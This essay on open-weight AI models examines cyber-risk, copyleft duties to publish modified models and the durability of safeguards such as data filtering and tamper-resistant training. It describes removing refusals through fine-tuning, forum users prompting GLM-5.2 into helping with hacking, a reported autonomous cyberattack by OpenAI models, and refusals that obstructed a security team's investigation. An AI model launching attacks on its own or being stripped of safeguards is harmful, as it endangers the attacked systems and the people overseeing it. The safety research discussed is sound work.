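Other estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI's estimate for the same model was about four months. The methods differ, so these numbers don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. UK AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the big jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

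On these estimates, if the security company had to release a model as good as the best closed ones, outsiders would get that ability a few months early. In that time, attackers could break into many unpatched systems, and the victims would be harmed even if the same attacks would have become possible later. This is still a smaller effect than giving people an ability they would otherwise never have had.

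An ordinary unrestricted version has no head start to give away, because the original model is already public.

### What attackers have done so far

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argued a few weeks before the end of October 2026 that if publishing a capable model with weak restrictions were disastrous, GLM-5.3 should have provided some evidence of it. GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for over a month, but he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than caused a sudden break.

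Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judge that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do. This seems to contradict Lambert's claim, but they could both be true, because Lambert was describing results rather than ability. Before criminals can do any damage with the model, they have to hear about it, set it up, find a target and get past the target's defences.

After a run of serious software flaws that people started calling "Black October", Lambert (2026) revisited his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He largely stood by it but was now "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He pointed to a test described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, in which Ament,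 Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 and about $1,000 of computing to attack recent versions of the Firefox browser. Lambert thought this showed how many things have to go right for an attacker, who would still have needed to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

The events of October are inconclusive. Defenders also report flaws, and many use closed models to look for them, so a surge in reports may mean the software is getting safer. Lambert also mentions a major security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, but considers that industry a poor guide because thieves were robbing it long before they had capable AI.

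In one incident where the models are named, however, only the defence depended on published weights. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* that in July 2026 OpenAI's closed models carried out an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, which used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to contain it.

Older evidence also suggests that unrestricted open models were not always a criminal's best choice. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, compared the models behind several of these services and found that two unrestricted open-weight models were worse at writing malicious code and scam emails than two older OpenAI models hosted by the company. Open models have improved greatly since then, so the result is mainly a reminder that an unrestricted model is of little use to a criminal if it does the task badly.

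Criminals have taken an interest in the newer open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Their method was to trick the original model with carefully worded prompts, which doesn't require a modified version.

Since the release of GLM-5.3, much of the new evidence has come from controlled tests, such as the simulated attacks that AsiaOne reported in October, and from people advertising modified versions. Neither measures how many victims there have been. The public record is too limited to establish whether attackers have used the model in serious incidents.

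The evidence is also likely to stay lopsided. When somebody misuses a hosted model, the provider has the logs and can publish an account of it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with private copies. The victim usually can't tell which model wrote the malicious code, or whether one did. A few months without reported misuse are therefore weaker evidence that an open-weight model isn't being misused than they would be for a hosted one. Police and security firms can also take a year or more to work out how an attack happened, which is another reason not to read much into the first few months.

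A confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would be little evidence for or against a publication duty unless investigators could establish which version the attacker had used. The duty would have made no difference if the attacker had used Z.ai's official release, which is not a modified model, or an unrestricted version that a volunteer had posted. The attack would count against the duty only if it used a model that a company had improved and would have kept private if a licence hadn't required publication.

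## Who should be able to restrict a modified model

Publishing a modified model takes control away from whoever restricted it. This is a loss only if the control was worth keeping, which is the fourth premise of the concern. The free-software movement, which invented copyleft, rejects that premise because it holds that the person who runs a program should decide what it does. Critics reply that other people also have a stake, because a scammer or a stalker would use the model against them.

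### The free-software case

The free software movement began with Stallman's GNU Project, which set out to build a free operating system. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms. Users may run a program for any purpose (freedom 0), study and change it (freedom 1), pass on copies (freedom 2), and pass on their own modified versions (freedom 3). The argument for these freedoms is that if users don't control a program, its developer does, and can use it to control them.

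Under the definition, a program that "arbitrarily rejects certain meaningful inputs" can still be free software, because users are free to run it, and freedoms 1 and 3 let them remove the offending code and share the result. The passage is about ordinary software, but it closely fits a model's refusals. On this view, a developer may release a model that refuses to discuss lock-picking, as long as users can remove the refusal. If they can't, the developer controls their computing, which is a defect regardless of what the model refuses to discuss.

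The definition also rules out the compromise of a licence that permits only changes that keep a model safe, because a program isn't free if users may make only the changes that someone else considers improvements.

Stallman (2023) was asked on a GNU mailing list in August 2023 whether language models are just data or more like object code. He tentatively concluded that it doesn't much matter, because a model is certainly part of what controls a system's behaviour and so ought to have a free licence. The classification could matter a great deal to a court, but Stallman was making a moral claim, which doesn't depend on whether copyright covers weights.

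In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman also argues against licences that ban harmful uses. He says a ban on fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime, and a ban on torture wouldn't stop a state that tortures, because that state's courts would have to enforce the licence. People also disagree about what is harmful. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals, which some campaigners would forbid, and he imagines a computer full of programs with conflicting conditions, including one that may process any vegetable except spinach. He also objects on moral grounds that toolmakers shouldn't have this power at all, just as a company that sells pens can't dictate what its customers write, even if that is an order to torture a dissident.

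Stallman leaves developers free to choose which functions they build. For a model, that freedom would include leaving virology papers out of the training data. It would presumably also include training the model to refuse requests, as long as users could undo that training.

The open-source movement has a similar rule. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says that a licence may not exclude any field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The rule's main purpose was to stop licences from shutting out commercial users, so it supports a right to remove a model's refusals about weapons less strongly than Stallman's reasoning does.

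Some AI licences, such as the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), forbid particular uses, including surveillance and crime prediction. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licences unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It objected partly because they don't require developers to release the model, its training data or its source code, so a company can use one and still have power over its users.

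### Locked devices

The right to change a program is of little use if the changed version won't run. Some manufacturers sold devices that contained GPL software but shut down when they detected a modified copy. Free-software activists named this tivoization, after the TiVo video recorder. According to the GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3*, manufacturers usually did it because they knew which features people would want to change.

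Version 3 of the GPL lets distributors add any feature, including digital locks, but leaves users equally free to remove it. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains that distributors must give users whatever they need to install modified software on their devices, which may include a cryptographic key. This rule covers products that consumers can be expected to use and exempts those made almost exclusively for businesses. The Fair AI Public License has no rule about keys, but it includes the GPL's related term on protection measures.

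If a phone came with a GPL-licensed model and a chip that ran only weights signed by the manufacturer, the owner would be entitled to what they needed to run altered weights, including weights with refusals removed. The GNU Project's view is that "a choice of masters isn't freedom", so the manufacturer couldn't avoid this by pointing out that other phones are available.

*Your digital life isn't yours* (Self, 2025), a Free Software Foundation article, makes the same case with farmers who can't repair their John Deere tractors because the company controls the software. The example is persuasive because the farmer pays for the lock and usually takes most of the risk of removing it. But a tractor can also affect the neighbours. American law forbids people to disable an engine's emission controls, but it doesn't give the manufacturer any say over other repairs.

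### People who never agreed to the risk

A licence is an agreement between a developer and a user. Other people harmed by the model's use, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam message, take no part in that agreement.

The comparison with a pen also leaves out that a model can supply skill its user lacks. A model connected to an email account or a command line can do much of the work as well. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 sometimes built a working attack from start to finish by itself. Stallman would presumably answer that fraud and hacking are crimes, but prosecution comes after the harm and requires a suspect. The developer also cannot withdraw the weights when it learns of the crime.

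Some advocates of openness share this concern. Lawrence Lessig is a law professor who founded Creative Commons and once sat on the Free Software Foundation's board. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, an interview from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 3, he compared open weights to a bomb that developers give away with no sure way to defuse it. When supporters of openness pointed to the security record of open-source software, he replied that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. He thought the models of the day were unlikely to pose a significant risk but that later ones might.

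The nuclear comparison has its own weakness, since a hospital can use a model to check its network but has no use for a warhead. Lessig said that open models may be the only way for developing countries to have AI. He wanted better protection, including refusals that users can't remove and switches in the chips that could turn off a dangerous model. GPL version 3 was written to defeat similar locks, so Stallman would object to the protections Lessig wanted.

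In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) argues that supporters of open AI systematically underrate deliberate misuse or accept it for the sake of knowledge. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a developer of open models, would hold such models to the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research.

Harm to outsiders is a good reason to let somebody restrict a model, but a weaker reason to let the developer do it. The pensioner chose neither the developer nor the scammer, and a company may train refusals to avoid bad publicity, satisfy a government or protect another product. An alternative, modelled on the emission rules, is for the public to decide which alterations are too dangerous and for the manufacturer to have no special authority.

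### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The argument became a political dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and reports suggested that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, opposed restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

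The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the original developer loses control at release, and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they think a ban is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as those the attackers have. They add that outsiders can examine open models for weaknesses and help fix them, while closed models can be stolen or fail in ways that nobody outside the company notices.

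The admission weakens part of their case. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time someone has demonstrated a harm, the weights that caused it are already on thousands of machines. Their comparison with open-source software has the same problem. People running a web server want the fix when volunteers repair a security flaw, but someone who chose a model because it doesn't refuse has no reason to install a version that does.

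Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't stop misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

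Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, whereas the letter's signatories assume it favours defenders. He feared, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even if all went well. He wanted mandatory safety tests to settle such questions before release.

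Neither side offered measurements, and both could be right about different fields. A software company that learns of a flaw can send a correction to every customer, though some will be slow to install it. Nobody can correct a weakness in the human immune system this way. A developer's refusals about pathogens may therefore be worth keeping even if its refusals about software flaws do more harm than good.

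### Who stands to gain

Many of the signatories make money from open models. Nvidia, whose chief executive shared the letter in his first post on X, sells the processors that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers to run them on. The 25 names on Nvidia's copy of the letter also include Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Meta and Mistral, which develop them, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

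*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that a lobbyist for nearly 200 start-ups said a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies. An executive at Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, warned that a ban would set an awful precedent, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), an article about whether the companies are sincere.

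Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free models can take its customers. Amodei acknowledged that some people had accused the company of wanting a ban for that reason. He said a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. The measures he supports would also hamper some of Anthropic's competitors. He wants to keep powerful chips from China, where Nvidia would like to sell them, and to stop industrial-scale distillation of American models. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique, though they accept action against unlawful copying.

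These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't determine which side is right. Stallman and Lessig both had little to gain financially, yet they reached opposite conclusions.

### Concentration of control

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the objection to developer control in its most general form. Howard argues that nobody can build a general-purpose tool that is impossible to misuse, so the only sure way to stop people misusing a powerful model is to keep it from them and offer a narrow, supervised service instead. But the company's own staff still have the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, the gap between them and everybody else could itself become dangerous, and criminals and governments would have strong reasons to steal the weights or bribe someone who has them.

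Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos, its model without cybersecurity safeguards, so a private firm already chooses who counts as a defender.

Governments can also interfere. Virginia Business reports on a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, which believed that people could bypass a safeguard on Fable's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that this didn't justify cutting off a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the signatories of an open letter warned that losing its capabilities could be dangerous. Customers can lose a hosted model through a decision that neither they nor the provider made. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, which protects its users from such decisions but also means that it can't be taken away from criminals.

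The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so Howard's fear that a few companies would have all the powerful models hasn't come true so far. Atkinson doubts that open models do much to weaken the largest companies in any case.

A publication duty could even add to the original developer's power, because a licence binds the people who receive a work but not the copyright owner who grants it. If weights are protected by copyright, a large company could release a model under a strict copyleft licence and keep its own improved version secret. Start-ups that fine-tuned the model for a public service would have to share the result, losing control of their work to a competitor.

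### A censored model retrained to answer

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company that later signed the industry letter, released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The original model tended to avoid such questions or repeat the official position, for example when asked about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

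This case is easy for Stallman's side, because someone removed a limit the developer had built in and shared the result. It's nearly as easy for people who worry about harm to outsiders, because an accurate account of 1989 doesn't injure anyone. This example would refute the fourth premise if that premise meant that a developer's control is always worth keeping.

A government could also retrain an open-weight model to deny a massacre that the original described accurately, and freedoms 1 and 3 would protect that version too. Perplexity had to decide for itself what a fair answer was. R1's MIT licence didn't require Perplexity to publish its version, but the company did, so outsiders could test the answers for a new bias.

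### A security team blocked by refusals

When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, American models refused some of its requests, and the company turned to GLM-5.2. These refusals have a legitimate purpose, but they also block people they aren't meant to stop. An investigator asking what malicious code does may use the same words as a criminal who wants to improve it, and the model can't verify who the user is.

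Free-software advocates would let the team remove the refusals. Their critics might well agree, provided the team used the modified model only on its own network. The two sides disagree only when the model is shared outside the organization. The Free Software Foundation also supports a right to keep changes private, so the team can have everything it needs without releasing anything.

The two sides disagree if the team offers its model to clients online. The GNU Project accepts network-use clauses, which would entitle the clients to the weights. Everyone else would depend on every client to keep the model safe.

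### Sexual images of real people

In the third case, the reverse of the first, a man trains an image model on photographs of a woman he knows so that it will produce sexual pictures of her. She is easy to identify and hasn't consented, and anyone with a copy of the model can make more of the pictures.

The developer's restrictions may have little to do with the woman's claim. The original model might have had no rule against nudity, and it could not have drawn her because its training data included no images of her. The person who modified it added the ability to draw her. A principle about who may remove a developer's restrictions therefore doesn't cover this case, and her claim would be just as strong if the developer had approved of the change.

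Free-software advocates don't have to defend the man. Stallman thinks a licence shouldn't restrict how software is used and that the criminal law should deal with wrongdoing, so he can consistently support a law against making or sharing such a model. But the maker is often anonymous, and his victim may not discover the pictures until they have spread. A developer that kept its image model on its own servers could block the request at the start. This is the best argument for developer control in any of the three cases, though it only works if the developer wants to block such requests.

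### Whether a neutral rule can sort the cases

It would be convenient to have a rule that produced acceptable outcomes without anyone having to judge a restriction's purpose. Four candidate rules give the following results.

| Who decides | Politically censored model | Blocked security team | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Censorship stays | Team needs permission | Blocked if the developer objects |
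| The person running the model | Censorship goes | Team can proceed | Allowed |
| Anyone the change could harm | Probably goes | Team can proceed on its own network | Blocked |
| The law where the model is used | Depends on the country | Usually allowed | Blocked in some countries |

In the table, asking the people who could be harmed gives the most appealing answers, but only because the table leaves out disagreement about who they are. A Chinese official could call an honest account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown a threat to public order. A politician could claim that a satirical cartoon harmed her. A model that helps people make pathogens puts everyone at risk, and no one can ask everyone. Somebody still has to decide which claims of harm count, which requires judging the content.

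Someone has to judge, so it helps to keep the questions narrow. The programmer Christopher Moran, who favours ethical licences for machine learning, warns in The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part II/II)* (2021) against terms like the JSON License's requirement that people use the software for good and not evil. Nobody can reliably comply with that or enforce it. Another licence, meant to prevent harm, excludes organisations that promote nuclear energy or warfare, which could deny malware detection to the operators of nuclear reactors. Moran prefers short lists of specific prohibitions. Stallman would object to those too, but with a list, users at least know in advance what they may not do.

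Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, would give the decisions at each stage to whoever controls that stage. In *Responsibility follows control*, on his site dri.es, he makes developers responsible for testing and release, product builders for what a model can reach, and users for deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release only if the release made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he thought one would eventually appear.

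Buytaert's threshold leaves out fraud and abuse, so it wouldn't stop the release of the model made from the woman's photographs. She would have to rely on rules against the person who made it and the site that hosted it. An unconditional duty to publish modified models wouldn't protect her either, because it would apply regardless of what a model produces.

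## Safeguards meant to survive publication

It would matter less who controls a published model if its weights contained nothing dangerous. Refusal training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge, and a little further training makes that knowledge accessible again. Several research groups have tried to build longer-lasting protection, mostly by controlling what a model learns in the first place.

A developer can train a model on papers about making viruses more infectious and then train it to decline to explain how. The developer can instead leave those papers out of the training data, so that anyone who wanted to misuse the model would first have to find the missing material and train the model on it.

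A model that lacks dangerous knowledge also can't help people with a legitimate need for it, such as vaccine researchers. If a hosted model has the knowledge, its provider can let it answer researchers whose identities the provider has checked and have it refuse everyone else.

### Filtering the training data

Several developers have said that they filter harmful text out of their training data, but they have given few details of what they removed or how well it worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering publicly. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For others, the researchers first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. To keep the tests safe, they asked the models about harmless knowledge that tends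 to accompany dangerous knowledge.

Their filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and let through those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total. Then a small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, classified the rest and let through the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main round of training and 9.36% in a shorter final round. That must have included a lot of harmless biology. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

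The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of two sets of biology questions. The filtering also withstood further training on the kind of text it had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training had failed with less than a tenth as much. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

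Fine-tuning on harmless text, in this case encyclopedia articles, didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models either, but it quickly disabled the safeguards used for comparison.

However, filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model did well when given the relevant abstract. An extra safeguard, which disrupts the way a model processes such text, worked against supplied text alone, but none of the defences the researchers tried withstood supplied text combined with further training.

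This matters less if a search engine can find the information, because the user could have read it without the model's help. But a model might still be better than a beginner at combining what it finds. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether large models that know a field also search it better than large models that don't.

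The experiment also used small models that were less capable than others of their size and hadn't been trained to hold a conversation, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions. Results elsewhere have been mixed. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues report that Wallace's team there found the filtering ineffective. Since developers rarely publish how much they removed, it's hard to tell whether the method failed or OpenAI used too weak a filter.

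The models withstood 10,000 steps of training, but each test took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $68 at an illustrative $2 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to train for 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think the real obstacle may be good training data. The research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and was fairly harmless by design. Truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble, because it takes expertise to recognise. The researchers released their models and code, but not the documents they had filtered out.

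### Why hacking is harder to filter than virology

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model, K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that this training also made the model steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

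Moonshot then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving a model three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two other models' scores on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released, without the security material | 81% |
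| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |

With the security material, the new model scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The higher failure rate could frustrate an attacker who needs to break into one particular system, but it hardly affects one who is willing to attack any weak system.

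Timing probably explains part of the result. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the new model started with what K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the training data from the first document.

How well filtering works also depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works on precise facts because only a few documents contain them. Without those documents, a model can't easily guess how a particular virus mutated. Hacking depends much more on general skill. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to read the code, work out what it does with unexpected input, and test their guess. A model can learn most of this from ordinary debugging. To filter it out, a developer would have to remove much of the programming ability that many customers pay for.

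Narrow filtering can fail in science as well. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing only a niche topic from training data doesn't give durable protection. They also say models may work out dangerous information from harmless documents, as a well-trained chemist might. If so, a filter that judges each document separately would miss the problem.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing the limit of what anyone can do in cybersecurity, and it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. In December UK AISI tested the published model on three new simulated networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which came out in June. This fits Moonshot's statement, since June was more than three months earlier. It also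 means that anyone can now download a model about as good at attacking networks as one that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Few developers train a model with and without the risky material and report both scores. Without those figures, readers could easily assume that the cuts had done far more.

### Training a model to resist change

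Another approach leaves dangerous knowledge in the model but tries to make it hard to recover through later training. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on a copy of the model, measures how much harmful ability the attack recovers, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. The developer also keeps training the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful.

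Mathematically, this is one optimisation problem inside another:

choose weights w to minimise: lost usefulness(w) + λ × harmful ability(w′)

where w′ = the most harmful weights an attacker can reach from w on a given budget

The attacker solves the inner problem and the developer solves the outer one. The number λ (lambda) sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for protection. Suppose one model loses 1 point of usefulness and leaves an attacker with 80 points of harmful ability, while another loses 5 points and leaves 30. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 9 (1 + 0.1 × 80) and 8 (5 + 0.1 × 30), so the developer picks the second model, which has the lower total. If λ is 0.05, the totals are 5 and 6.5, so the developer picks the first.

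The developer can't solve the inner problem, which would require finding the best possible attack, so the simulations cover a few short attacks that need little compute. Casper and colleagues note that each of these methods trains against only a narrow class of tampering, so a model can resist the simulated attacks very well but remain weak against longer or different ones.

That seems to be why early claims didn't hold up. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences fail after several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. Part of this gap may come from the different units, because one step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples a step, as in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps would be 4,800 examples. But independent testers also found that defences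 which last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, an early method, out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because two earlier evaluations had found that it held up poorly under further training and made models less fluent.

The results from 2026 are no better. In *Systematically Stress-Testing LLM Safety Under Fine-Tuning and Tampering*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team used those researchers' published weights, so it can't have weakened the defences through errors in reproducing them. For each combination of model and attack, the team searched for the settings that did the most damage, and it counted an attack only if the model kept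 at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, some models appeared dangerous because they agreed to every request, even though tampering had left them unable to give useful help.

All 21 models failed against at least one attack, and each reached more than 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests. *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026) addresses why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

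These findings don't count against data filtering, because Hossain and colleagues measured whether models still refused and deliberately didn't consider models that lacked knowledge of a subject. A filtered model might agree to help with a weapon but get the science wrong.

### Putting risky abilities in removable parts

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A company that wants a version with virology for approved laboratories and a version without it for everyone else has to train two models, which is extremely expensive if they are large. Researchers at AE Studio, an American software company, worked with Anthropic on a way to get both versions from a single training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

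The method adds small groups of extra units, called modules, to each layer of the network, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, training updates its general weights as usual. When it trains on virology, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training then always updates the module, but updates the general weights only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. The developer can later delete the module or leave it in.

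The output of each modified layer is just a sum:

output = general part + m₁ × first module + m₂ × second module + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each.

The researchers scored each model against an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.5 on a subject means the model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary one did halfway through its training. In a first test on children's stories, a small model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with the module for that topic on. It scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off, while a model trained without such stories scored 0.65. The scores for missing topics don't fall to zero because a model can learn much about one kind of story from the others.

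A model with 800 million weights gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The researchers also trained models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module reduced performance more in the larger models, relative to an ordinary model of the same size, but they were still better than the smaller models at the deleted subjects.

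GRAM did especially well with badly labelled data. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, it separated the sensitive subjects much better than filtering did, because a filter misses unlabelled virology text and the general weights then learn from it. Most real training data is badly labelled, so this result may matter more than the others.

There is much less evidence that deleted knowledge stays deleted. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge with about 500,000 tokens of text, and GRAM held up roughly as well as filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used around 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with substantially more data or computing power should expect to recover some of the ability.

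Nobody has shown that the method works in a finished product, either. The tests measured how well models predict text, not what they can do, and the researchers haven't yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. It also concedes that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Given Moonshot's results, hacking seems likely to be one of them.

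The researchers mainly had hosted models in mind, but a developer could also delete the risky modules and publish the rest. Amodei mentioned the research in Anthropic's July statement as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

### What a duty to publish does to these safeguards

All these methods are meant to make misuse expensive. If it costs $50,000 to gather the data that restores a model's virology knowledge, nearly everyone with less money or expertise will be unable to do it. But if one person pays and publishes the result, everyone else can download it.

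Criminals would mostly ignore a duty to publish, so a published model with the filtered knowledge restored is more likely to come from an honest company. Suppose a vaccine maker takes a filtered model whose licence has a network-use clause, trains it on its own archive of virus research, and offers it to a few partner hospitals through a website. The company has a good reason to restore the missing knowledge, and it obeys licences. The clause entitles the hospitals to the weights, and any of them may pass the weights on.

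In the earlier illustrative calculation for refusals, the duty to publish added only 550 of 10,000 interested people, because volunteers would probably have published a version anyway. Filtered knowledge is much harder to restore, so suppose that 60% could still run the restored model but only 0.1% could produce it. Volunteers with the right data would be rare, so the chance that the duty was responsible for publication might be 80%. The duty would then add 10,000 × (60% − 0.1%) × 80%, or about 4,800 people. All these figures are invented, but they illustrate how a duty to publish can undo more of a safeguard's effect when the safeguard works better against individuals.

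| Safeguard | What a misuser must do alone | After somebody publishes a restored version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Train the model a little further | Gone, but it was weak already |
| Tamper-resistant training | Find an attack the developer didn't prepare for | Gone for that model |
| Data filtering | Gather expert material and train on it | Gone for that subject, intact for others |
| Deleted module | Teach the missing subject again | Gone for that subject, intact for others |
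| Filters and checks on a hosted service | Get past the provider | Intact on that service |

A duty to publish modified models does the most damage when the modification restores knowledge from confidential or scattered sources. If the knowledge came from a textbook anyone can buy, a misuser could have given the relevant pages to the filtered model, which *Deep Ignorance* found to be an effective way to supply what the filtering removed. The filtered version of K3.1 Pro already solves 81% of Moonshot's hacking tasks, so publishing a restored version might add about ten percentage points.

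The original developer of a model isn't bound by its own licence, so it can publish the general part under copyleft and keep the virology module for approved laboratories. But if a company adds its own module to somebody else's copyleft model and clients use it through a website, they can claim the module along with the rest of the modified model. In the 800-million-weight experiment, each module had only about 49 million weights, so a single small file could restore the missing subject for everyone who had downloaded the general part.

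A broad duty could also discourage measurements like Moonshot's. To measure the effect of its filtering, the company had to train a version without it, which was better at hacking than the one it released. If a firm did the same with a model under the Fair AI Public License, which also covers byproducts of training, it might have to hand over the more dangerous version too. The firm could avoid that risk by skipping the comparison, but there would then be less evidence about whether filtering works.

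However, most modified models would be harmless to publish if they started from a filtered one. If a retailer accidentally weakens such a model's refusals and has to release the result, the public gets a model that refuses less often but still lacks knowledge of dangerous biology. The problem is limited to people who deliberately train the model on the missing subject, and there should be far fewer of them.

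Whether the duty covers training data matters a great deal to those people. The weights are enough to remove refusals, and the data adds little. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out of a model also takes data, which is the expensive part. If the vaccine maker publishes only its weights, it restores virology to one model, which will be out of date within a year or two, and later filtered models will still lack the subject. If it also has to publish its archive, as contextual copyleft might require, anyone can use the same documents to restore virology to every later model.

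## Publication rules that keep some limits

A rule for modified models could require less than full publication by exempting the most dangerous models, accepting documents instead of weights, or letting companies delay release. The security company with forty approved clients is a useful test case for each design, because an unconditional network-use clause would let any client post the company's hacking model online.

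| Rule | What becomes open | What control remains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
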